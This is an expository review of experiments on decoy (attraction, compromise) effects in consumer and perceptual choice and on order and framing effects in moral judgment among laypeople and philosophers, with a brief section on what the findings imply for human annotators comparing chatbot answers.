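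| Range doubled, inferior to both gambles | The same larger shift | No shift | −3.8 |

Doubling the range didn't strengthen the attraction effect, and the effect disappeared when the decoy was inferior to both gambles. Pairwise normalization also fails here, because it predicts a shift towards the target in the last row. Tversky and Simonson's relative advantage fits these results better, because it gives any option superior to the decoy the same maximum score of 1.

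The attraction effect was small. When the same people chose once with each close decoy, the share who switched in the predicted direction exceeded the share who switched the other way by about 7.2 percentage points on average. The difference was 24.1 points in a 1999 experiment by Kaisa Herne, which also used real money but offered gambles of equal average value. Castillo also tested regularity by comparing choices with and without a decoy. Close decoys raised the share choosing the safer gamble by 5.3 points, mostly because of one pair of gambles, and had no clear effect on the share choosing the riskier one.

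Castillo takes the negative result in the last row as evidence that a wider range gives an attribute more weight, as Kőszegi and Szeidl assume. The evidence for this is weaker, because the −3.8 is significant only at the 10 percent level. The reversal was much stronger, at −9.1, among people who saw the safer gamble's decoy first, but participants also drifted towards safer gambles as the session went on, which would push this figure down. Among people who saw the decoys in the opposite order, the figure was 1.3.

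Participants differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Castillo classed 100 of the 207 as consistent, including 46 who made the same choices in both halves of the session. Another 68 fitted the dominance explanation, and only 3 fitted range weights. Ten showed the attraction effect when one gamble dominated the decoy, but their choices shifted the opposite way when both did. The remaining 26 fitted no pattern. These classes are rough, because Castillo counted people as affected by a decoy if it changed their choices in at least half the relevant pairs, and some would meet that standard by chance.

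### Whether the comparison is efficient

Some researchers think decoy effects are a by-product of a sensible way to process information. The brain has a limited number of neurons, and each can fire only within a limited range of rates. If neurons encode values relative to what is on offer, the same cells can help someone tell one dollar from two and one million dollars from two million. Landry and Webb cite work showing that, given these limits, this relative encoding, called normalization, minimizes mistakes.

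In a model by Paulo Natenzon, a rational but poorly informed person shows the attraction and compromise effects because similar options are easier to compare. As a simplified example, suppose a buyer knows nothing about three pairs of headphones (a target, a competitor and a decoy), so all six possible rankings are equally likely. The buyer then learns that the target is better than the decoy. Three rankings remain, and the target beats the competitor in two of them, so without further information the buyer should choose the target.

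This argument assumes that the decoy's quality is independent of the target's. But experimenters usually make the decoy by copying the target and making the copy slightly worse. The target would then beat the decoy even if the target were terrible, so a buyer who knows how the decoy was made learns nothing from it about how the target compares with the competitor.

Bushong and colleagues also doubt that inference from the choice set explains most of the evidence. People show range effects with gambles whose odds and prizes are stated, and with percentage scores, which everyone knows run from 0 to 100. Inference may still plausibly play a role with gambles, since people can know the exact odds and be unsure what a gamble is worth to them. But this doesn't answer the objection about copies, because anyone can see that the decoy is a worse version of the target.

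Normalization can cause mistakes in particular choices even if it reduces them overall. In Landry and Webb's model, people can prefer a product with a new feature to one with a better version of an existing feature, even when the new feature adds less value.

### What knowledge should change

If decoys work by giving people information, experts should be less affected. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes shoppers who are unsure how much they value an attribute but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. They use the choice set to infer what others want and what the market offers, then choose accordingly. Someone who already knows the market and their own tastes has nothing to infer, so the effect should disappear for them. In Natenzon's model, the effect should shrink as people become better at judging the target and competitor directly.

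If people choose what is easiest to justify, settled preferences should protect them from the decoy effect, but knowledge alone may not. A wine expert can know a lot about two bottles and still not know which one they prefer. In Georgios Gerasimou's version of this account, people who can't rank the target against the competitor use the decoy to choose between them. The effect might be stronger among professionals who expect to have to defend their decisions.

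Range weights and pairwise normalization predict that knowledge alone gives no protection, because the distortion happens after the person has scored the options. An audio engineer who is certain that the scores are 6 and 2 for one pair and 2 and 6 for the other should shift as much as a beginner with the same scores. A strong preference protects experts and beginners equally. In both models, if the cheap pair scored 7 for cheapness instead of 6, the buyer would choose it with or without the decoy.

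Decision field theory also predicts that someone with a strong preference will usually choose before the decoy has much influence. But an expert who is torn between two options and thinks about them for a long time could show a larger attraction effect than a beginner who decides quickly.

An experiment that finds no effect among experts is therefore hard to interpret unless the experts found the original choice difficult. Similarly, the 46 people in Castillo's experiment who never changed their choices may have been immune to decoys, or may just have had a clear preference for safe or risky gambles.

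## Decoy experiments on products, gambles and shapes

The first decoy experiments described each product with two numbers, much like the headphones. Adding a decoy typically raised the target's share by around 10 percentage points, and sometimes by more than 20. Many marketing researchers came to treat the effect as dependable. Then in 2014 two papers reported dozens of failed attempts to produce it with pictures, tastes and words. Researchers have since disagreed about which kinds of option the effect applies to.

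### The first experiments

Huber and colleagues had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets. In their beer example, the target costs $1.80 a six-pack and is rated 50 out of 100 for quality, while the competitor costs $2.60 and is rated 70. They tested decoys in four positions. The table shows where each decoy would fall in the beer example and the average gain in the target's share across all six categories.

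| Decoy | What it adds to the set | Gain for the target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80, quality 40 | A wider range of quality | 13 |
| $1.80, quality 30 | A much wider range of quality | 13 |
| $2.20, quality 50 | A price between the other two | 4 |
| $2.20, quality 40 | A wider range of quality and a price in between | 8 |

Overall, the target gained 9.2 points. The average gain was 16 points for television sets but 2 for lotteries. Students chose the decoy about 2 percent of the time, so nearly all of the target's gain came from the competitor. The beer with a quality of 30 didn't help the target more than the beer with a quality of 40, although it should have if decoys worked only by widening a range. Castillo later observed a range effect with gambles, but it worked in the opposite direction from the attraction effect.

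Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53 percent, compared with 56 percent with the decoys. Huber and colleagues think the difference was small because students repeated their earlier answers. It's also possible that many students had preferences the decoys couldn't shift.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested the attraction and compromise effects on 372 marketing students. He printed each attribute's range across all brands on the market, so students had less reason to infer from the choice set what counted as expensive or good. The table shows the percentage who chose each beer and car.

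| Option | No decoy | Its own decoy | Its rival's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer at $1.90, quality 65 | 31 | 43 | 19 |
| Beer at $2.80, quality 75 | 69 | 77 | 55 |
| Car with ride quality 83, 24 miles per gallon | 39 | 62 | 23 |
| Car with ride quality 73, 33 miles per gallon | 61 | 76 | 33 |

All four options gained share when their own decoy was added, contrary to regularity.

Simonson promised half the students confidentiality and warned the rest that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for their reasons. The warning strengthened the attraction effect. Among the warned students, 87 percent chose the $2.80 beer when the decoy favored it and 53 percent when the decoy favored its rival, a gap of 34 points. Among the others, the gap was 10 points. Averaged over the four options, the warning widened the gap by about 17 points. This supports Simonson's idea that people choose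 what they can most easily justify, and gives reason to doubt that accountability protects professionals from decoys.

In Simonson's test of the compromise effect, a brand's share of students' choices was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when the brand was in the middle of the set than when it wasn't. The increase was statistically significant for nine of the 11 brands. The warning made little difference here.

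In his cleanest test, students chose between two batteries. One lasted 12 hours with a 2 percent risk of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4 percent risk. The questionnaire also described a third battery, which was unavailable. When the third battery lasted 10 hours with no risk, 66 percent chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours with a 6 percent risk, only 40 percent did. Nobody could choose the third battery, so it couldn't have taken choices away from either of the others.

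Heath and Chatterjee (1995) meta-analyzed earlier experiments in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*. Decoys led people to violate IIA throughout, but to violate regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Simonson's $1.90 beer gained 12 points, more than this pattern would suggest.

Some of the early effect may have come from what people inferred about other buyers. Huber and colleagues had suggested that people might assume every brand on offer was popular, including the decoy, and lean towards similar brands. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, found support for this with beer, cars and television sets. The decoy's perceived popularity, people's knowledge of the product and their involvement in the task all helped explain the size of the effect.

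Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) measured the effect in money. Their participants still preferred the target when it cost up to 8 percent more than the competitor.

### Pictures, tastes and words

Shoppers usually judge a television by looking at the screen rather than by reducing it to a price and a quality score. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) therefore ran 19 experiments, reported in *The Limits of Attraction*, in which people could see, taste or read about at least one attribute instead of being given a number for it. Participants drank Kool-Aid, ate jelly beans, compared photographs of hotel rooms and chose between films. The decoys included a bruised apple, a half-strength drink and the sequel *Speed 2*.

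None of the 19 experiments produced a significant attraction effect. The target's share rose in three, stayed the same in two and fell in 14. Some of the falls occurred because some people chose the decoy instead of the target, but the target also usually did worse among people who didn't choose the decoy. The clearest fall was for a bottled water, which went from 70 percent to 52 percent when Duck Fart Spring Water was added. Frederick and colleagues call this kind of fall a repulsion effect. Most of the other falls could easily be chance, especially since two experiments had only about 70 participants each.

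These products also differed from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to numbers, so Frederick and colleagues kept the options the same and changed only how they presented them. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73 percent chance of $197 and a 28 percent chance of $516, with a 23 percent chance of $507 as the decoy. Some participants read the chances as percentages, and others saw them as the shaded part of a wheel. Another experiment, with 791 people, used smaller prizes. In a third, 240 people chose between televisions and saw either a quality rating or a picture of that quality.

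| Options | Target's share with numbers, without and with decoy | Target's share with images, without and with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles with large prizes | 14 → 28 | 24 → 26 |
| Gambles with small prizes | 21 → 37 | 34 → 35 |
| Televisions | 33 → 57 | 53 → 35 |

The attraction effect appeared in every row when options were described with numbers, but in no row when they were shown as images. In the two gamble experiments, however, the target's share with the decoy present was almost the same in both formats. The formats differed mainly without the decoy, when people who read "28 percent" were less willing to take the risky gamble than people who saw the probability on a wheel. The decoy may have removed a reluctance caused by the numerical format.

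A repeat of the television experiment with 4,033 people browsing the web gave less clear results. In the version with numbers, 16 percent chose the decoy, and adding it changed the target's share from 29 percent to 28 percent. Frederick and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose the decoy was clicking at random and that each of the other options had received as many random clicks. After they subtracted these clicks, the target's share rose from 10 percent to 23 percent with numbers and did not change significantly with pictures. The effect with numbers is plausible, but its size depends heavily on this assumption, and the raw figures show no violation of regularity.

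Frederick and colleagues also asked people to supply the numbers themselves, by rating televisions' pictures or estimating gambles' chances. Participants who rated the pictures before choosing showed a small attraction effect, with the target's share rising from 34 to 41 percent, while those who chose first showed no significant effect. Estimating the chances before choosing a gamble didn't produce the effect.

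Frederick and colleagues knew of only five published studies that had found the effect with less stylised options, and they couldn't replicate any of them. They also failed to replicate a well-known example from Dan Ariely's *Predictably Irrational*, in which a decoy raised the target's share from 32 to 84 percent in a class of business students. They did reproduce the effect with materials from an older experiment by Ratneshwar, Shocker and Stewart, which paired numerical ratings with verbal descriptions of quality, but the effect disappeared when they removed the numbers.

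Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the attraction effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than they expected given their experiments' statistical power. Eleven is still more than the average of four or five false positives expected from 91 tests at the usual 5 percent level if no decoy had any effect. Meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect substantially smaller.

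### Whether the tests were fair

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect requires people to recognise easily that the target is better than the decoy, and to have no strong prior preference between the target and the competitor. For example, adding a worse grape drink to the options won't lead someone who hates grape drinks to choose one.

This is a reasonable objection to some of the 19 experiments. When Frederick and colleagues added a less attractive hotel room at the same price as the target, 13 percent of participants chose it, so some people evidently didn't see it as worse. Strong tastes could also have hidden an effect in the experiments with fruit, jelly beans and film stars.

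The objection is weaker for the gambles. In the experiment with small prizes, the target offered $33 and the decoy $30, and their wheels had identical shaded areas. Almost nobody chose the decoy. In a follow-up with nearly identical wheels, people estimated the chance of winning at 71 percent on average for the safer gamble and 28 percent for the riskier one, when the true chances were 73 and 28. People could read the wheels and could evidently see that the decoy was worse, yet it had no effect. A general preference for safe gambles can't easily explain this, because the same decoy did have an effect when the chances were given as percentages.

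Trendl and colleagues tested choices between films in 2021. They designed the choices to meet the conditions in the reply and still found no attraction effect. Their result makes it harder to blame the earlier failures on careless choice of materials, at least for products that people judge by overall liking.

### Amounts that people can see

Numbers may matter because they let people compare amounts. If so, pictures that show amounts should work as well. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, distinguish visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as length or volume, from those they don't, such as colour or shape. For example, people can see one bottle as twice as big as another, but they don't see green as twice as much colour as red.

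They asked about 1,500 people to imagine buying olive oil. Everyone saw a photograph with a large full bottle and a small full bottle, and read that larger bottles cost more. Some also saw a decoy, which was the same size and price as one of the full bottles but contained less oil. The large decoy raised the share choosing the large full bottle from 42.5 to 69.9 percent. The small decoy raised the share choosing the small full bottle from 57.5 to 80.1 percent. These figures exclude the 24 people who chose a decoy, far too few to account for the gains.

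The effect persisted in further experiments that added price tags or moved the decoy from the middle of the picture to the side. It also persisted when Brendl and colleagues stacked the bottles vertically, with the competitor between the target and its decoy. That last result counts against the idea that the decoy works like an optical illusion, making the bottle beside it look bigger.

In another experiment, people chose a seat for a debate from a chart without numbers, trying to sit as close as possible to both speakers. One seat was closer to the speaker on the left and another was closer to the speaker on the right. A third seat was slightly worse than one of these two. When the third seat moved from the left side to the right, the share choosing the better seat on the right rose from 39.8 to 58.4 percent.

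With attributes such as colour, the effect reversed. In experiments with 6,005 adults, Brendl and colleagues found that decoys reduced the target's share. They suggest that people may group the target with the decoy because they look alike, and then judge the target more harshly because the decoy is poor. If a shop sells one white shirt and two blue ones, for example, ugly buttons on one blue shirt may put a customer off the other blue one.

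This distinction explains the jelly beans better than the wheels. People can see how much of a wheel is shaded, and participants estimated it accurately, so the decoy should have worked there. Brendl and colleagues claim only that visible amounts make the effect more likely, which allows for such exceptions. The oil bottles also met Huber, Payne and Puto's first condition unusually well, because a bottle with less oil at the same price is obviously a worse buy than a full one. We therefore can't tell from the oil decoy's success whether the visible amount or the obvious inferiority mattered more.

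Charts fall between numbers and photographs because they show numbers as positions that people can compare by eye. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic) tested decoys in scatterplots and found an attraction effect in two of three experiments. The third was inconclusive.

### Shapes with a right answer

Some experiments remove taste by asking people which of several shapes is largest. *Not Just for Consumers* reported attraction, similarity and compromise effects with such a task. This was important because people judging the size of rectangles don't need to justify a preference. The study was one of the five that Frederick and colleagues failed to replicate.

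Rectangles make it difficult to design a proper decoy when the task is to choose the largest one. Suppose the target is 6 centimetres wide and 4 tall, and the competitor is 4 wide and 6 tall, so both have an area of 24. A decoy 5 wide and 4 tall is clearly worse than the target, because it is narrower and no taller, but it isn't worse than the competitor on both dimensions, because it is wider. However, its area is only 20. Anyone who judges area directly will see that the decoy is worse than both of the others, and it will give them no reason to favour the target.

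This may help explain why results with shapes have been unstable. *Pair-wise Comparison Difficulty Mediates the Attraction Effect* discusses work by Mikhail Spektor and colleagues, who found that the effect reversed when they stopped arranging the shapes in a line. Brendl and colleagues cite a similar reversal in size judgments when experimenters changed which shapes were next to each other, though the same kind of change did not affect choices between olive oil bottles. Timing also matters, since people in *Impact of Presentation Order on Attraction Effect* who saw the options one after another showed a mixture of attraction and repulsion effects.

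In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) recovered the attraction effect with shapes by making the decoy clearly inferior to the target and only to the target. This supports Huber, Payne and Puto's view that people must notice that the decoy is inferior to the target. It doesn't explain the results with the wheels, where people apparently noticed this and the decoy still didn't produce the effect.

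### How strong the record is overall

Cai and Pleskac's meta-analysis, *Where are the context effects?*, covered 23 papers with 29,538 observations. They distinguished the target's relative share, which compares it with the competitor, from its absolute share of all choices. Attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably changed relative shares, but attraction and compromise effects only weakly raised absolute shares.

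The evidence against IIA is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity. The two measures give nearly the same result when almost nobody chooses the decoy, as with the olive oil, but they differ when more people choose it, as in the web survey on televisions.

Cai and Pleskac also found that nearly all the studies had arranged the options' attributes in one specific way. Leading models, including decision field theory, make very different predictions for other arrangements. A large average effect in this literature therefore comes mostly from options that researchers arranged in the same way.

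An attraction effect is most likely when people can compare attributes as amounts, can see at a glance that the decoy is worse than the target but not worse than the competitor, and have no strong preference already, though it can fail even then. The compromise effect has had less scrutiny. Simonson's tests of it used only numerical attributes, so they give little guidance about products that people judge by look or taste.

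### What this predicts for written answers

Two answers from a chatbot may differ in accuracy, clarity and tone, which an annotator has to judge by reading because none of them comes with a number. The closest evidence is the work on verbal descriptions, where the attraction effect shrank or disappeared. The 9-point gain from 1982 and other figures from numerical choices are therefore poor estimates for written answers. If an annotator compares two long answers and a third, generally weaker one is added, these experiments give little reason to expect a reliable shift towards whichever of the two it resembles.

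These experiments don't rule out such an effect either. Their verbal descriptions were short accounts of products, whereas an annotator may spend several minutes with a page of text. Written answers also have some attributes that people can see as quantities, most obviously length. If three otherwise similar answers run to 100, 200 and 400 words, an annotator might prefer the middle one as a compromise, though none of these experiments tested that.

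Decoy effects are most likely when two of the options are near-copies. For example, a language model can produce two answers to the same prompt that are almost identical, except that one contains a wrong date. The annotator can easily see which is better, as with the full bottle and the part-empty one. That might draw them towards the correct copy and away from a quite different third answer. But the error might also make them suspicious of everything the two copies share, which would produce a repulsion effect. Part of that suspicion could be reasonable, because an error in one copy may be evidence about the other. Both effects have occurred in experiments on products, but there is no good way to predict from those experiments which would occur here.

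The annotation form could also matter. If annotators must score each answer for accuracy and helpfulness before choosing, they create numbers like those in the classic experiments. This might produce a small attraction effect, as with the television ratings, or none, as with the gamble estimates. Annotators also read long answers one after another, and results with shapes shown sequentially were mixed, which is another reason not to assume a particular direction.

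All these predictions require an annotator to see at least three answers, because a set of two has no decoy. An order or framing effect between two answers would be a different problem. Even if a third answer produces no attraction effect, the choices may violate IIA, because two nearly identical good answers can split the votes, as two recordings of Beethoven's Eighth do.

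## Order and wording effects in moral judgment, among laypeople and philosophers

Most experiments on order and framing effects in moral judgment use one of two problems, which philosophers and psychologists have discussed for decades.

### The trolley and disease problems

Kamm's example uses a runaway trolley, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In the version called Switch, a bystander can save five people only by flipping a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path, which kills him. Most people think it is acceptable to flip the switch but wrong to push the man.

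The standard explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the man's body stops the trolley, whereas in Switch the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the other problem, usually called the "Asian disease" problem, in 1981. In one version, a disease will probably kill 800 people, and participants choose between two programmes. Some participants read that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They are told that 600 people will die under Programme A, while Programme B has a one-in-four chance that nobody will die and a three-in-four chance that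 all 800 will. Both programmes save 200 people on average. People tend to choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

### Experiments on laypeople

In 1996, the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill made a similar change to the wording of Switch. People were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the description said that this would save the five than when it said it would kill the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that with either wording, everyone knew that diverting the trolley would save five people and kill one. Petrinovich and O'Neill also found that the order of the cases affected verdicts on Switch, but only when the case before it was similar.

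Matthew Liao and colleagues tested order effects in 2012 with a third case, called Loop. The side track in Loop curves back to the main one, so the trolley would come round and hit the five if it didn't first hit the one person on the loop. As in Switch, the agent only flips a switch, but as in Push, saving the five requires the victim's body to stop the trolley. The majority verdict on Loop depended on which case people had read first. Of those who had just read Push, 56 percent disagreed that diverting the trolley was permissible, compared with 34 percent of those who had just read Switch.

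Order has little effect on verdicts about Push. In a 2008 experiment by Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues, 94 percent of people found it acceptable to flip the switch when they read Switch first, compared with 78 percent when they read it after Push. For pushing the man, the figures were 48 percent when Push came first and 46 percent when it came second. In *Order effects in moral judgment*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) argued that order affects verdicts only on acts that people normally accept, and only when people have just read a case in which they rejected the act. They tested five cases, starting with either the most or the least acceptable. When the most acceptable case came first, 32 percent said that the agent shouldn't flip the switch and 76 percent said he shouldn't push the man. When the least acceptable came first, the figures were 68 and 80 percent. There were only 25 people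 in each group, so the exact figures are uncertain.

One explanation is that people try to be consistent, but only up to a point. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man sees that flipping the switch also kills one person to save five, and condemns that too. Someone who has just approved of flipping the switch could reason the same way and approve of pushing the man, but pushing him to his death seems too clearly wrong.

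Order also affects judgments of more ordinary cases. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron (1996) told people about Nick, who sells a car to Kathy and lies to her about a manufacturing defect. In different versions, Kathy is a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When people read the stranger version first, 88 percent rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger. When they read the friend version first, only 66 percent did.

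Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Someone new to such cases could learn from Push, for example, that good results don't always justify killing a person, and then apply that lesson to Switch. Those who read Switch first judge it without that lesson. This explanation is less plausible for people who have known both cases for years, which is one reason to test philosophers.

### How many verdicts change

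Experimenters usually report that a change of order or wording made a statistically significant difference, meaning a difference too large to attribute to chance. Significance doesn't measure how many people the change affected. Suppose 50 percent of one group of 1,000 people approve of an act, compared with 55 percent of another group of 1,000 who read the cases in a different order. The difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it could arise if only 5 people in every 100 would have answered differently in the other order. With larger groups, even smaller differences can be significant.

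Demaree-Cotton estimates how often a change in framing, which for her includes a change of order, would alter a person's verdict. If 90 percent of people call an act right under one description and 20 percent do under another, she infers that 70 in every 100 would have answered differently under the other description. By the same method, 22 in 100 people would have judged the lie about the car differently in the other order, and 78 would have given the same answer. She collected the published results on moral judgments that allowed this calculation. Among those with a significant effect, an average of 80 percent of verdicts would have stayed the same, with a range of 60 to 96 percent across results.

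This average covers only the 30 results in which framing had a significant effect. Including the judgments that framing didn't affect would raise it. But Demaree-Cotton left out experiments that asked people what they would choose rather than what was morally right. This excluded Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment and the disease problem, which usually produces larger shifts. She also expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions on which people have firm views, such as whether torturing a child is wrong. Research on non-moral attitudes supports this, but she acknowledges that it still needs testing for moral ones.

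Framing can also weaken a verdict without changing it. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that this is a problem even if framing rarely changes which verdict people reach. For example, a person might call pushing the man clearly wrong in one order and only slightly wrong in the other. If they then weighed that judgment against a theory that permits pushing, they might keep the judgment in the first case and give it up in the second.

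### The 2012 study of philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with graduate degrees, academics with graduate degrees in other subjects, and people without graduate degrees. Most of the philosophers came from departments with highly ranked doctoral programmes. Everyone rated acts on a seven-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". The table shows the percentage of each group who gave Switch and Push the same rating. The last row is a subgroup of the philosophers.

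| Group | Switch first | Push first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graduate degree | 53 | 68 | 15 |
| Graduate degree in another subject | 55 | 71 | 16 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 | 19 |
| Philosophers with a PhD who specialised or claimed competence in ethics | 50 | 75 | 25 |

The order effect was at least as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The differences between groups could easily be due to chance, especially since the ethics subgroup had only 91 people, so the study doesn't show that philosophers are more susceptible. But if training in ethics greatly reduced the effect, the effect in the last row should be much smaller.

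Order also affected philosophers' comparisons of harmful acts with harmful omissions. In one pair of cases, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer that person their own. According to figures collected by Demaree-Cotton, 38 percent of philosophers rated the two equally when they read about the snatching first, and 25 percent did so when they read about the failure to help first. Among people without graduate degrees, the figures were 44 and 33 percent. In a similar pair about oxygen, however, reading about the harmful act first made both groups less likely to rate the two equally, so starting with the worse case did not have a consistent effect.

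A third set of cases concerned moral luck, in which two people behave identically but only one causes serious harm. For example, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl. The order effect was smaller for these cases. Across all three groups, 68 percent rated the two people's conduct equally when they read the lucky case first, and 60 percent did when they read the unlucky case first. A second moral luck pair showed a 4-point shift in the other direction, just short of statistical significance.

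### From verdicts to principles

Philosophers might give unsteady verdicts on particular cases but have stable principles. To check this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked at the end of the experiment whether using one person's death as a means to save several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as saving them in a way that kills one person as a side effect. They counted people who answered "worse" as endorsing the doctrine of double effect.

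*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch before Push, but only 46 percent if they had read Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that the philosophers reached their verdicts partly because of the order and then chose a principle that fitted. Those who read Switch first were more likely to rate the two cases differently, which the doctrine justifies. A difference in knowledge between the groups can't explain this result, because everyone had read the same cases by the time they answered.

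The difference was larger when the order of the moral luck cases also encouraged the same tendency. Seventy percent of the philosophers who saw both pairs of cases in orders that favoured unequal ratings endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 percent of those who saw both in orders that favoured equal ratings. Among those with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 percent. The size of this difference is surprising for such a well-known doctrine, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman hadn't predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect answers about double effect, so this result particularly needed repeating.

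Order effects were less consistent for other principles. Depending on the order of the cases, 29 or 45 percent of philosophers said that people should receive different punishments for outcomes that differ only by chance. But among those with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figure was 38 percent in both orders. Order had no significant effect on philosophers' views about whether killing is worse than letting someone die.

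### Time to reflect and claims of expertise

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether the first study's results arose because participants answered too quickly or because most of them weren't experts on these particular cases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all with PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics. They contacted only departments they hadn't approached for the first study.

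Half the participants, chosen at random, were told to reflect on each case and consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it. After reading a case, they had to wait at least 15 seconds before they could see and answer the question. The others received no special instructions.

Everyone read Switch and one other case. The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, the agent pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into the path of the runaway vehicle. The agent uses the victim as a means, as in Push, but doesn't touch them.

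On a scale where 4 meant neither good nor bad and higher numbers meant worse, the average rating for Switch across all participants was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Order therefore moved the average from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push fell from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. This difference is also significant, but it could arise if 30 in every 100 people lowered their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs, and some of those 30 might still have called the act bad in both orders.

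The percentage who rated Push and Switch equally rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, it rose from 46% to 70%. The order effect was slightly smaller among philosophers than among the other academics, but not significantly. The study is therefore good evidence against a large protective effect of philosophical training, though a modest one remains possible.

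The instructions to reflect doubled the typical time spent on the first trolley case, from 49 to 98 seconds, and reduced the share of people who rated the two cases equally from 54 to 39 percent. But the order effect didn't shrink. This suggests that haste was not the main cause, although a philosopher would think about a case for much longer than 98 seconds before writing about it.

In background questions near the end, 77 percent of the philosophers said they were already familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40 percent said they'd had a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20 percent claimed expertise on them. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers. The share who rated the cases equally rose from 26 percent when Switch came first to 56 percent when it came second among professors who specialised in ethics,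 and from 42 to 52 percent among the remaining philosophers.

Specialists may not be more susceptible. Their figures come from only 99 people, and this was one of many comparisons, none of which was significant. Comparisons within the philosophers also had less power to detect a modest benefit of expertise than the comparison with other academics. But if claiming expertise or a stable opinion were a good sign of immunity to order effects, these groups should have shown little or no shift. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising. They still doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would change her ratings with the order, but they have yet to find a level of expertise that reduces the effect.

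The effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not reappear. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 59 percent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 percent of the others. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a 16-point effect like the one in 2012. However, the second experiment put disease problems between the trolley cases and the question about principles, and it left out the moral luck cases. Only 66 philosophers who hadn't heard of the earlier research took part under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few to tell whether the effect had disappeared.

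Which case philosophers read did affect the principles they endorsed. After reading Drop, 32 percent said that harming someone face to face in order to help others was morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22 percent after reading Push. The evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on particular cases is much stronger than the evidence that it affects the principles they endorse.

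### Lives saved and lives lost

The same participants also answered two problems of the Asian disease type, one about a disease and the other about a nuclear accident. Each person saw one problem framed as lives saved and the other as deaths. The table shows the percentage who chose the gamble in the first problem they saw.

| Group | "Will be saved" | "Will die" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
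| Philosophers | 32 | 79 | 47 |
| Other academics | 43 | 83 | 40 |

The effect of wording was about the same for philosophers and non-philosophers, and far larger than the order effects in the trolley cases. It was no smaller among people instructed to reflect, even though they were specifically told to consider other ways of describing the case. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects or had expertise on them.

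The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the effect could be rational if people read the numbers as minimums. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" that at least 600 will. The certain programme would then sound better in the first wording and worse in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact. They add that the wording should then have mattered as much in the second problem, but people's choices there were closer to an even split. The second reply is weaker, because someone who read the numbers as minimums might still want to choose consistently with their first answer.

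This result also appears outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which intelligence analysts showed larger framing effects on such problems than college students did.

### "You", "Jim" and a clean smell

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether moral judgments depend on who performs the act. They used a well-known story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 prisoners. Their captain offers to free the other 19 if a visitor shoots one. The visitor was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other. Participants said whether the visitor was morally obligated to shoot.

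Of the 40 undergraduates, 19 percent of those who read about themselves said they would be obligated, while 53 percent of those who read about Jim said he would be. The 62 professional philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36 percent saying that they would be obligated and 9 percent saying that Jim would be. Tobia and colleagues found a similar reversal in a version of Switch, where 89 percent of philosophers said that they were permitted to flip the switch and 64 percent said that a man called John was. In an earlier study of undergraduates by Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz, the figures were 65 percent for themselves and 90 percent for someone else.

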